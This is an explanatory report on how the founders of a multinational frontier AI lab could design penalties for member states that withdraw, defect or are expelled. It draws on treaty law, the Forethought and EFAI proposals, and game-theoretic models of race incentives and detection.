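# Exit penalties in a joint international AI lab

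## What a joint AI lab is and what it means to leave one

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several states own and oversee. Its members pool money, computing power and staff to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The usual argument for such a lab is cost. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and they doubt that any mid-sized economy could sustain a program on that scale alone.

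No joint international AI lab has yet worked at the frontier, so no state has left one. The founders would still have to consider exits before signing, because members learn from the lab, and a member that has learned enough may expect to do better alone. An exit penalty is any loss that the founding terms impose for leaving the lab or breaking its rules. What a member can lose depends on what it contributes and what it receives, and existing plans differ greatly on both.

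### A lab with a monopoly: "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought. It uses Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites from the 1960s, as its model and includes a draft treaty in plain English. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

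The lab would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are countries that the semiconductor supply chain depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, but China and Taiwan could both join later.

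Members buy equity, which determines their votes. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that refrain from unauthorised frontier training 10%. Later joiners, which may include companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, which in the draft treaty include amendments and enforcement of the lab's rules, need two thirds of the votes. The proposal's main text also requires two thirds of the founding members to consent to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this requirement.

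The omission is serious for exit terms. No coalition can reach two thirds without the United States, so under either version it could veto any penalty against itself. Under the treaty text, it might also be able to impose penalties on others on its own. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of at most 77 points of voting equity, or at least 67.5%, which is just over the threshold.

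Members give up independent frontier work in return for their place in the lab. Forethought calls this a ban in its summary, though the draft treaty reads more like a licence. A member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) only with the lab's approval and under oversight to check that the model won't become able to automate much of AI research. The lab can change the threshold. Forethought thinks most of the benefit of an international project comes from a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in fact, and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would allow the lab to slow development at dangerous moments.

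Members receive influence over decisions, the right to buy frontier chips, and a share of profits in proportion to their investment. They also get every benefit the lab grants to non-members "in good standing", meaning countries that have neither trained large models without permission nor attacked a member. Those countries can pay to use models that the lab opens to outsiders, trade in AI-made products, and collect a fraction of the profits. Countries out of good standing lose all AI-related trade.

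The draft has no withdrawal clause, but its rules for non-members imply penalties for leaving. A state that left and trained nothing above the threshold could presumably claim good standing. It would lose its votes and its right to buy frontier chips. It might also lose its investment, since the draft does not specify what happens to a departing member's equity. If the state also began its own frontier training, it would lose good standing and the trade that depends on it. Most of the punishment is therefore for starting a rival program rather than for leaving.

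### A lab without one: the European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a real but unfinished project. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's launch statement of 2 December, names seven initiating states: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They are working with the European Commission and plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment.

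The lab's first phase has a headline budget of over €1 billion, but much of that is not cash. According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, private partners have committed €800 million over five years in funding, computing time and engineering support, and the launch statement does not state how much money will reach the lab. The founding partners include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium*, a Polish newspaper report, attributes the whole sum to those two firms.

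The states' own contribution, which is still under study, would be 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night, less than half of the 24,000 that Abecassis and colleagues count in Jupiter, the German public supercomputer.

The plan calls for two legal bodies. A European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a form of joint body under EU law, would pool the public computing capacity, and other states could join it later. The lab would be a non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder. It would hire researchers, choose projects and divide computing time among them. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

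Neither Libnanews nor Super Express reports any rules on leaving. The founders had not yet set up either body at the launch, so the statutes that would normally contain such rules were still to come. However, EU legislation on these consortia does cover departing members.

EFAI may not fully qualify as a frontier lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says that EFAI will work on frontier models and aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Yet the funding for its whole first phase would not pay for one leading training run in 2027 at the price that Abecassis and colleagues project. They would answer that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier for less money through better design. EFAI's research agenda also leans towards better design, with work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation.

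For a member considering leaving, the largest difference from Forethought's plan is that no account of EFAI mentions a limit on what members do outside it. Super Express places the initiative among the Polish digital ministry's wider efforts, which include Polish language models. A member can therefore run a national program and stay, so it gains no new freedom by leaving. It gives up a claim on shared computing time and some say over the lab. That loss could be small, because the founders favour open science. If the lab publishes its models, a former member can download them like anyone else, but the founders have not yet decided on the licences.

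Other plans fall between these two. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, without the United States or China. It would aim to reach the frontier and would guarantee members access to its models. People often call such schemes a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites CERN as a precedent for sharing resources across nationalities. CFG was commenting on a plan by France, Germany and the Commission to launch a non-profit lab in early 2026. That plan looks like EFAI's forerunner. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, listed models of the physical world among the plan's early priorities and reported that funding, location and leadership were still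 undecided in February.

### Withdrawal, defection and expulsion

Withdrawal means leaving openly, by giving notice under the founding treaty. Defection means breaking the lab's rules, above all by running a rival program, whether or not the state has withdrawn. A state can also withdraw without defecting. Expulsion means the other members end a state's membership against its will.

Terms that treat the three alike will have unintended effects. Suppose a lab with a monopoly expels a member for secret training. If the duty not to train rests on membership alone, expulsion frees the member to train, which is what it wanted. Forethought's test of good standing partly avoids this because it also applies to non-members. The draft treaty lets members refuse an applicant by a two-thirds vote, but it does not expressly let them expel an existing member.

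The first thing a departing member can take is its people. Its nationals may go home knowing which methods worked and which failed, and knowing the failures is often as useful. CFG recommends teams of mixed nationality so that resources flow to the best projects, but such teams would also give every member citizens who know the work from the inside. Under Forethought's plan, the lab would contract development out to one or more companies, so the know-how would build up there instead. The plan names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates.

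The location of the machines also matters. In EFAI, a state would contribute hours on public computing infrastructure, and any of those machines on its territory would stay there if it left. Forethought would put half of the lab's computing power in the United States, so a US exit would be far more dangerous to the other members than New Zealand's.

The leaver might also take model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Forethought's split keys and kill switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project this way.

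A state that leaves the lab leaves behind the money it has already spent, its votes, its claims on future profits, and its hosted access. Hosted access means using a model that runs on someone else's computers, which the host can switch off. In Forethought's draft, the lab also owns all intellectual property, including the models. This gives the remaining members a legal claim against a state that copies the weights, but very little recourse against a researcher who remembers how the training worked.

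### Five kinds of exit penalty

Founders have five main instruments for making departure costly:

- Under forfeiture, the leaver gets back nothing, or only part, of what it paid in.
- A deposit is an asset that a member hands over in advance, usually to a third party called a custodian, and recovers only if it complies.
- With vesting, members gain rights such as access to models in stages, so that an early leaver loses the stages it has not yet reached.
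- Linkage ties membership to benefits outside the lab, such as the supply of chips and cloud computing.
- A restart commitment is a promise by the remaining members to resume their national AI programs if one member defects.

Any exit penalty has to meet three conditions. The expected penalty must be at least as large as the temptation to leave, which is what a member expects to gain by leaving before counting any penalty (the staying condition). Membership, including the chance of one day facing the penalty, must be worth at least as much to a state as never joining (the joining condition). And when a member does leave, those who must apply the penalty have to prefer applying it to waiving it (the enforcement condition). The first two conditions are in tension, since a larger penalty gives members more reason to stay but makes a cautious government less willing to sign.

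### What the law allows when a treaty is silent

If the founders write no exit clause, as in Forethought's draft, the general law of treaties applies, set out mainly in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, the presumption under Article 56 is that no state may leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

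Practice is mixed on whether a state can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause, the UN Secretary-General took the view that it could leave only if every other party agreed. The World Health Organization's constitution has no withdrawal clause either, so when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for the current year. It gave that notice in January 2025.

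A joint AI lab has a budget, staff and weighted votes, so it resembles the health body more than the human rights covenant. A departing government would argue that this kind of organisation implies a right to leave. The others could reply that a monopoly on frontier training makes no sense if members can leave it. They might add that Forethought's draft is explicitly an interim arrangement, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If that counts as a provision on termination, Article 56 and its exceptions would not apply, and the leaver would probably need everyone's consent. It is hard to say who would win. Neither the United States nor France is a party to the Convention, and although much of it binds all states as custom, lawyers disagree about whether Article 56 does. There is less uncertainty for EFAI because its consortium would exist under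 EU law.

The default rules on expulsion are no more helpful to the remaining members. After a material breach, Article 60 lets the other parties end the treaty in their relations with the offender only if they all agree, so one ally of the offender can block expulsion.

After a lawful exit, a former member under Article 70 still owes the debts and other obligations that have already arisen, but is free of future ones unless the treaty provides otherwise. A promise not to train frontier models would lapse on the day the withdrawal took effect. Founders who want that promise to bind former members, or want to penalize a rival program begun two years after departure, have to write those terms into the treaty from the start.

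## How large a penalty has to be

An exit penalty has to be large enough to keep a tempted member in the lab, but small enough that states would still agree to it. Drafters need to know both limits before they choose an instrument. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no penalty will work, and the founders have to change something else about the lab.

A first estimate of how large the penalty has to be uses four quantities. S is the value of staying, L is the value of leaving before any penalty, P is the size of the penalty, and q is the chance that a member who leaves actually suffers it. S, L and P need a common unit, which could be money or a rougher score for national advantage. They count only what happens from the day of the decision onward, so money that a member has already paid in matters only if leaving would get it back.

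### The smallest penalty that keeps a member in

A member that stays gets S. A member that leaves gets L and loses P with probability q, so it can expect L − qP. Staying is at least as good if S ≥ L − qP, and rearranging this gives the staying condition:

qP ≥ L − S

Suppose staying is worth 100 to a member and leaving is worth 130, so the gain from leaving is 30. If the probability q that the penalty is imposed is 0.6, the penalty P must be at least 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The penalty has to exceed the gain because the leaver has a 40% chance of escaping it. A small q makes the required penalty unrealistically large. At 0.1, P would have to be at least 300, three times the value of membership.

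The value of q can depend on several events. To punish a secret rival program, the other members must find it and then agree to act. If they have a 75% chance of finding it and an 80% chance of acting once they do, q is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. An open withdrawal doesn't have to be detected, so q rises to 0.8, and a penalty of 37.5 is enough to offset the same temptation. This is one reason to set a higher penalty for defection than for withdrawal. Another is that if the penalties were equal, a member might skip the notice and go ahead in secret.

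Drafters can easily count a loss twice. For example, a member that leaves loses its hosted access, but S already includes the value of that access, so it shouldn't be counted in P too. A benefit that stops automatically acts like a penalty with q close to 1, because nobody has to vote to end it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does a similar calculation for two countries that agree to pause frontier development, but fixes the penalty and works out how likely detection has to be. In the worked example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation before the cost of monitoring, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer, and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats undetected gains 0.7 over cooperating. Timely detection leads to an open race, which leaves the country 2.2 worse off than if it had cheated undetected. A 32% chance of timely detection (0.7 ÷ 2.2) is therefore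 enough to deter cheating.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a country that cheated anyway at this level of monitoring would succeed 68% of the time. The condition therefore protects only against governments that correctly work out whether cheating is worthwhile. Gan also concedes that the national values in the example aren't based on evidence. The temptation could well be larger in a shared lab than under a pause, because a country that leaves a lab takes staff and know-how with it.

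### The largest penalty that states will accept

A government deciding whether to sign has to think about the day it might need to leave. An election could bring in a party that opposes the lab, or the lab's research could turn away from what the country needs. Let r be the chance of such a bad turn, after which the state has to leave and face the penalty. N is the value of never joining, and X is the value of leaving after a bad turn, again before the penalty. The joining condition is:

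(1 − r)S + r(X − qP) ≥ N

The first term is membership that goes well, and the second is a forced exit less the expected penalty. Solving for P gives the ceiling:

P ≤ [(1 − r)S + rX − N] ÷ (rq)

In the same invented example, suppose that never joining is worth 80. After a bad turn, staying is worth −20 and leaving is worth 60. With r at 0.2, the value of joining is 80 + 12 − 0.12P, so P can be at most 100 before joining is worth less than never joining. Any penalty between 50 and 100 would keep members in without deterring states from joining. With r at 0.4, the value of joining is 60 + 24 − 0.24P, so P can be at most about 17. Keeping members in still requires a penalty of at least 50, so no penalty can do both. This is the case whenever r exceeds about 0.29.

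If r is below one in six, there is no ceiling on the penalty. Once P passes 133, a member in trouble would rather stay and endure −20 than leave. At such a low r, a state that expects this still does better by joining, whatever the penalty. Founders who think forced exits are that unlikely can set a harsh penalty, provided the governments they want to recruit agree with them about r. A cautious government will also give a large loss more weight than its odds suggest, which lowers the ceiling.

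### Whether the others would apply it

If the remaining members would rather waive the penalty than apply it, the enforcement condition fails. The probability q that they apply it is then close to zero, whatever the treaty's terms, and no penalty P is large enough to deter exit.

Gan's model includes a version of this test. A country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own program or keep waiting. In the example, restarting recovers a strategic stake worth 1.2 at an extra cost and risk of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible. If the stake were half as large, the country would do better to wait, and the threat would not deter a rival that knew this.

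Raising P can make enforcement less likely. If the penalty is a halt to chip sales, for example, a longer halt costs the supplier more revenue and gives its government more reason to look for a compromise. A drafter who doubles P and assumes q will stay the same may end up with a weaker threat.

### What widens the range

The gloomier version of the example, with r at 0.4, is a useful test of what founders can do when no penalty works.

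| Change to the example | Smallest penalty that keeps members in | Largest penalty that states accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 17 |
| q rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 33 | 11 |
| S rises from 100 to 110 | 33 | 42 |
| The treaty excuses three quarters of bad turns | 50 | 67 |

Making the penalty more certain, by raising q, doesn't help here because it deters states from joining as much as it deters members from leaving. The expected penalty qP would still have to be at least 30 to keep members in and at most 10 to attract them, which is impossible for any q. When some range of expected penalties does meet both conditions, a higher q is useful because it allows a smaller P.

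Raising S gives members less reason to leave and more reason to join. But if the extra 10 comes from know-how that a leaver can take along, L and X also rise by 10. A range of workable penalties still opens, from 50 to 58, but the lab needs a larger penalty than it would if leavers lost the benefit.

The treaty could also excuse withdrawal for stated causes, such as an amendment that the member voted against or the lab's failure to provide promised access. In the example, no penalty works unless the excuses cover at least two thirds of bad turns. If the excuses covered every bad turn, states would sign however large the penalty was, because membership would be worth 84, compared with 80 for staying out.

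A tempted member may claim an excuse it doesn't have. If false claims succeeded one time in three, q for that member would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and the smallest effective penalty would rise from 50 to 75. That is above the ceiling of 67 in the table, so allowing excuses but policing them badly could eliminate the range of workable penalties that the excuses had created.

Trade agreements have long had clauses that let a government suspend its obligations when a domestic industry is in trouble. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model these clauses as a repeated game in which neither government can foresee its own future political pressures. They find that escape should be possible but carry a penalty. Governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too small, and abandon the whole agreement when a severe shock comes if it is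 too large. They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude, because the initial terms are less binding.

This applies only partly to a lab. A government that uses a trade escape clause accepts the penalty and goes back to cooperating in the next period, but a member that leaves a lab knowing its methods can't give that knowledge back. The comparison fits a temporary suspension of membership better than an exit.

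### Penalties that transfer value and penalties that destroy it

The staying condition includes the leaver's loss from the penalty, but not what the other members gain from it or what it costs to keep the penalty ready. If a leaver forfeits 50 in cash, the remaining members can receive that 50. If chip suppliers stop selling to the leaver, it may also lose 50, but the other members receive nothing and the suppliers lose sales.

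The joining condition is much easier to meet if the penalty is transferred to other members. If the members are all alike and every penalty is paid to those that remain, each state expects to receive as much as it pays. The penalty then cancels out of the joining condition, leaving (1 − r)S + rX ≥ N. Even with r at 0.4, joining is worth 84, compared with 80 for staying out, so states would accept the penalty of 50 that keeps members in. If the penalty destroys value instead of transferring it, they would accept a penalty of only 17.

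Among real members, a state with a fragile coalition government would expect to pay more often than it collects, and a cautious state would dislike the risk even if it expected to collect as much as it paid. Still, a penalty paid to the remaining members is easier to accept than one of the same size that is destroyed. It also gives those members a reason to collect it, which helps enforcement. But they may come to profit from a partner's departure, and could make its membership unpleasant in the hope of a payment.

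Destroying value can still be worthwhile. Kobielarz (2022), in *A Theory of International Unions with Exits*, studies a union whose members all follow one spending policy, benefit from each other's spending, and may change their preferences after joining. The exit cost is a pure loss. It sometimes keeps a member in the union when that member would rather leave, and it takes something from a member that leaves anyway. But it also makes the member's partners less likely to leave. Kobielarz shows that this benefit can outweigh both harms for every member if enough partners are at risk of leaving and each departure hurts enough. The invented example leaves out this benefit because it holds S fixed. If a penalty makes the partners more reliable, S rises, and the table shows how much difference an extra 10 can make.

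Kobielarz also calculates the exit cost that would lead each member to leave only when its departure benefits the group. This cost equals the net loss its departure would cause the other members, so it varies by member unless they are all identical. Under Forethought's plan, the American penalty would have to be far larger than New Zealand's.

A deposit is costly even for members that never leave, because they give up what the money could have earned elsewhere. If this cost is 5 units, S falls to 95 and, with r at 0.2, the workable range shrinks from 50–100 to about 58–67. At a cost of 10 units, the range disappears. *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of research on voluntary pledges, covers such transaction costs along with two benefits that simple models omit: the pledge can compensate the injured party, and offering it can signal that a partner means to comply. Unlike a deposit,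 a promise to cut off a leaver's chips costs little to maintain but a lot to carry out.

### Why leaving should sometimes pay

A drafter might want to ensure that leaving is never attractive. Brewster (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, explains that deterring every breach of international law requires removing the violator's whole gain, adjusted for the chance of detection. Compensating the injured party is enough if the aim is to allow efficient breaches, in which the violator gains more than the others lose. Posner and Sykes (2011), in *Efficient Breach of International Law*, favour this second approach, in which states compensate others for the losses their violations cause but face no further punishment.

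In the invented example, the state gains 30 by leaving. If the other members lose 20 in total, everyone can be better off if the state leaves and compensates them. With q at 0.6, a penalty of about 33 gives an expected payment of 20. A penalty of 50 would keep the state in and forgo a net gain of 10. If the others would lose 200, however, a duty to compensate them would stop the departure as firmly as a punishment would.

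Withdrawal and defection differ in how much damage they do, which is another reason to treat them separately. A rival frontier program could expose the remaining members to accidents, a faster race and perhaps domination, so the compensation rule would also justify a very large penalty for defection. A state that withdraws and trains nothing does far less damage. Punishing it as harshly would discourage states from joining without protecting anyone.

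The drafter also doesn't know each member's L, and the member has no reason to reveal it. Suppose L is equally likely to be anything from 110 to 190. Deterring exit in every case would take a penalty of 150, but with r at 0.2, states refuse to sign if the penalty is above 100. A penalty of 100 keeps every member whose L is 160 or less, which is five cases in eight. A state that knew its L was 190 would sign, because it could leave later and expect 130 after the penalty.

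Beshkar (2010), in *Optimal remedies in international trade agreements*, models a related problem in which governments know how much domestic pressure they face to restrict imports, but their partners don't. With no penalty, every government would claim to be under severe pressure. The penalty is retaliation through tariffs, which hurts both sides, so the best penalty is the smallest that makes false claims unprofitable. Beshkar finds that this penalty is greater than zero but less than proportional to the breach. If only proportional retaliation is practical, the partners do better to authorise it only some of the time, so a q below 1 isn't necessarily a flaw.

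The argument for small penalties depends on penalties destroying value. Beshkar notes that full compensation can work efficiently when governments can pay each other in cash. For a lab, this suggests using cash penalties up to the other members' loss and making sparing use of penalties that destroy value.

Harsh terms may also change how the majority behaves. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* argues that easy exit can hold a federation together, because members that can leave are harder to exploit. The argument applies most where power is unevenly spread, as it would be in a lab where one state holds 52% of the votes. If a large penalty let the majority neglect smaller members, r would rise for those members, and in the example a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough to close the range.

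Bordignon and Brusco, however, argue in *Optimal secession rules* that agreed rules for leaving are useful once a federation breaks up but can do harm beforehand, if they make a break-up more likely and members benefit from the union's apparent stability. Bozzoli and Pommey (2026) describe a similar trade-off in ordinary contracts in *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*. In their model, a project owner learns privately how costly it is to continue after its partner has already put in its effort. Freedom to leave suits the owner but weakens the partner's incentive to work hard. Members of a lab also commit money and people before they know who will stay, so stability is a real concern. It seems to matter more in a lab of equals than in one with a dominant member, where exploitation is the more obvious danger.

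### Estimating S and L

A drafter can start estimating S, the value of staying, by pricing what membership provides. If outsiders can buy hosted access to similar models, the market price is a guide. If they can't, they would have to train one, and Abecassis and colleagues' projection of $2.8 billion for a leading run in 2027 gives an idea of the cost. The drafter then adds the value of votes and expected profits, and subtracts the contributions still due and the value of any national work that the lab's rules forbid. To estimate L, the value of leaving, the drafter starts with what the leaver could achieve with the people, machines and knowledge it would take along, then subtracts the cost of working alone.

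Strategic advantage is much harder to price. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reduces the stability of an AI agreement largely to one question: how much would defecting raise the defector's chance of winning the race? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about a moratorium on superintelligence, supply a formula for two states that can each pause or race. A state's expected payoff is:

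chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own system stays under control if that state wins, and s′ is the corresponding chance for its rival. Each is 1 if the state in question pauses and 0.85 if it races. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). C is the harm from losing control of the system, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on how uncertain the technology is.

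If two evenly matched states both pause under low uncertainty (0.1 in the model), each has a 50% chance of winning, but a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. With W and C both at 1, pausing is worth 0.50 and racing 0.57, so the temptation to race is about 0.07. With q at 0.6, removing that temptation takes a penalty of 0.12, roughly an eighth of the value of a safe win. If C is only 0.5, the penalty has to be 0.22. If C is 1 but W is 0.7, racing is worth slightly less than pausing, so no penalty is needed.

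The exact figures don't apply to a joint lab, because its remaining members would keep working after an exit. The leaver would therefore have a lower chance of winning than against a rival that had paused, though it would start with the lab's know-how. The required penalty would probably still be sensitive to beliefs about W and C. In these figures, fairly small changes in those beliefs move it from nothing to more than a fifth of the prize, so a drafter should use a range for L and test the penalty at both ends.

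Governments may also misjudge the prize. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others, which would make W, and therefore L, lower than many officials assume. But a government acts on its own estimate, so the penalty has to match that estimate even if it is inflated. Persuading a member that the prize is smaller would then help deter it from leaving, as a larger penalty would. They illustrate the case for racing with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being the only one to hold back, and warn that little beyond the order matters. Such payoffs can show that a temptation exists, but dividing them by q would not give a meaningful penalty.

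Some mistakes would show before anyone left. If the drafter has set L too low, members may duplicate the lab's facilities at home, rotate staff through it quickly, or threaten to leave during budget disputes. If the penalty is too high, states may ask for observer status or offer only token contributions, and a member that regrets joining may stay but pay only the minimum. An error in q could stay hidden until the first member leaves and the others fail to act.

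A long period without exits proves little, because it could result from a well-chosen penalty, a very useful lab or trapped members. Voluntary contributions are a better sign, since a trapped member has little reason to make them. Founders would also need to repeat the whole estimate periodically, because L is likely to grow as the lab advances, and a penalty that was large enough at signing could be too small a few years later.

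## Why the temptation to leave grows as the lab advances

Suppose that when members sign the treaty, leaving a joint AI lab is worth 30 more than staying, and that this gap doubles every year as the lab advances. The treaty sets an expected penalty of 50, which allows for the chance of escaping it, and the penalty grows by 20 a year as members pay in more money.

| Years after signing | Temptation to leave | Expected penalty | Does the penalty hold? |
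|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | Yes |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| 2 | 120 | 90 | No |
| 3 | 240 | 110 | No |

The temptation to leave exceeds the penalty a little after month 16. Starting the penalty at 100 instead of 50 only delays this to about month 27, because an amount that keeps doubling eventually outgrows one that rises by fixed steps. If the temptation doubled every six months, it would equal the original penalty at month 6.

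Recent figures suggest that drafters should plan for conditions to change within months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of China's. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, although the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve. A member that could get the chips might therefore have a data centre for a rival program before the penalty in the table fails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI coding agents now do so much AI engineering that AI progress may be starting to accelerate itself. This evidence doesn't measure the temptation to leave, but it is a reason for a treaty to review its exit terms more often than every few years.

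### What progress changes

A nearly finished system is a bigger prize for a leaver because less work remains. If the loser of a race gets nothing, the temptation to leave is roughly:

(chance of finishing first alone − share in the lab) × value of the finished system

At signing, a member might have a 10% share and a 5% chance of finishing first alone, with the system expected to be worth 300. It would expect to lose 15 by leaving. Once the lab has found out which methods work, the member's chance of finishing first alone could be 30% and the system could be worth 600. It would then expect to gain 120 by leaving.

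Progress doesn't always increase the temptation to leave. If a member's chance of finishing first stays below its share, a more valuable system gives it more reason to stay. A small state without its own chips may never be tempted to finish the work alone, though it could still take what it knows to a richer outsider.

Progress also leaves the other members less time to respond. In Gan's example of a pause, one country is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later runs faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frontier. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. If inspectors kept working at a rate that was just sufficient at the start, their chance of catching a cheat in time would fall from 32% to about 17%. Restoring deterrence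 would take more than twice as much monitoring, and the two countries stop finding the monitoring worthwhile at month 18.9.

A joint lab could have even less time. A departing member's staff have worked at the lab's own frontier, so Gan's case of two equally capable countries is a closer match. Cooperation between equals lasts 12.4 months if a 12-month lead is decisive, and can't start if a six-month lead is enough. These figures rest on illustrative inputs and assume the rival is paused, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the figures.

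A notice period can recover some of this time when a member leaves openly. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits training, so that members can respond quickly if an outsider starts building. In a joint lab, notice also protects the members that stay, which is a reason to make the period longer.

Finally, a member that leaves and finishes first might become too powerful to punish. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines an extreme version, in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues report doubts from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents, and from others who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

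The remaining members might also threaten to sabotage the departing member's project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that such threats keep the peace only while rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. They think that rivals can probably do both while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. A drafter who can't settle these questions should rely more on losses that take effect on departure than on punishments that come years later.

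### Promises that a rising member cannot make

The lab could promise a tempted member better terms, but the promise may not be credible. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* takes up a puzzle that Fearon posed in 1995, which is why two sides fight a costly war when they should be able to agree on a division that leaves both better off. Powell argues that they can agree on how to divide today's benefits but can't bind themselves to future divisions. A side that is gaining power will demand more later, and the other side, knowing this, may fight while it is still strong.

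For a lab, breaking up is the equivalent of fighting. Suppose members A and B can share benefits worth 20 this year and 200 in later years. If they split up now, each can secure 90 alone, so staying together gains them 40 in total. But by next year, B could secure 150 alone. B would then accept no less than 150 of the remaining 200, which leaves 50 for A. Even if B gives up all of this year's 20, A can count on only 70 by staying, so it leaves with 90. If B could secure only 120 alone next year, A could count on 100 and would stay.

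In general, bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from staying together. Here the shift is 60 and the surplus is 40.

B might be the state that hosts most of the machines, and A might be a state whose money or researchers matter most in the early years. A could not win a race and leaves only because it expects B to exploit it. An expected penalty of 20 would keep A in the lab but would not change B's behaviour. Voting rules or split control of the model weights would address the exploitation itself, if B couldn't later escape them.

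Powell also cites Fearon's work on bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power. A lab's know-how is one example, because each month of shared research improves what some members could do alone.

The evidence for this mechanism is limited. As Powell concedes, it requires a very large shift in power, and countries can often offset a loss of power by arming. The best statistical support comes from American state politics. For example, when Democrats expected to lose control, they were more likely to impose procedures that make policies harder to change. Control of a legislature can change at once when a few seats change hands, but it is much less clear what would shift power between countries that quickly. A sudden jump in AI capabilities might, while slower progress would leave time to renegotiate.

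### When the end is in sight

Governments that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to cooperate, because one that cheats can lose the others' cooperation later. Suppose each round has the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for racing: 4 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual cheating and 0 for cooperating alone. A government that cheats while the other cooperates gains 1 now and, if cooperation then ends for good, loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is always at least one half.

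If both members know which round is the last, this reasoning fails. In that round they have no future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. In the round before it, they know that both will cheat in the last round whatever they do now, so they cheat then too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, back to the first. A lab that dissolves once it has built AGI would have a last round, and so would Forethought's interim arrangement, which gives way to new terms by 2045 at the latest.

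Cooperation in a real lab wouldn't necessarily unravel from the start, because nobody knows which training run will produce the decisive system. With these payoffs, it starts to break down when members think the next run is more likely than not to be the last. Unravelling also depends on members gaining by cheating in the final round. If the expected penalty in that round is more than 1, cooperation can survive there and therefore in every earlier round. The penalty matters most at the end of the project, when the schedule in the table is weakest.

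Fixed expiry dates have a related problem because, as Finke points out, developers who are confident that limits will lapse can use the remaining time to prepare for expansion. But a close expiry date can make cheating pointless. In Gan's 36-month pause, a follower that starts a secret program after about month 32 can't catch up before the pause ends.

### Whether the prize is worth the danger

A state that leaves to race for AGI also risks a disaster that would harm it along with everyone else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, contains a simple model of this choice. Two blocs have an agreement, and if one defects, the other abandons it too and they race. Continued cooperation is worth 1, while defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither bloc has a reason to defect if:

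value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × defector's chance of winning < 1

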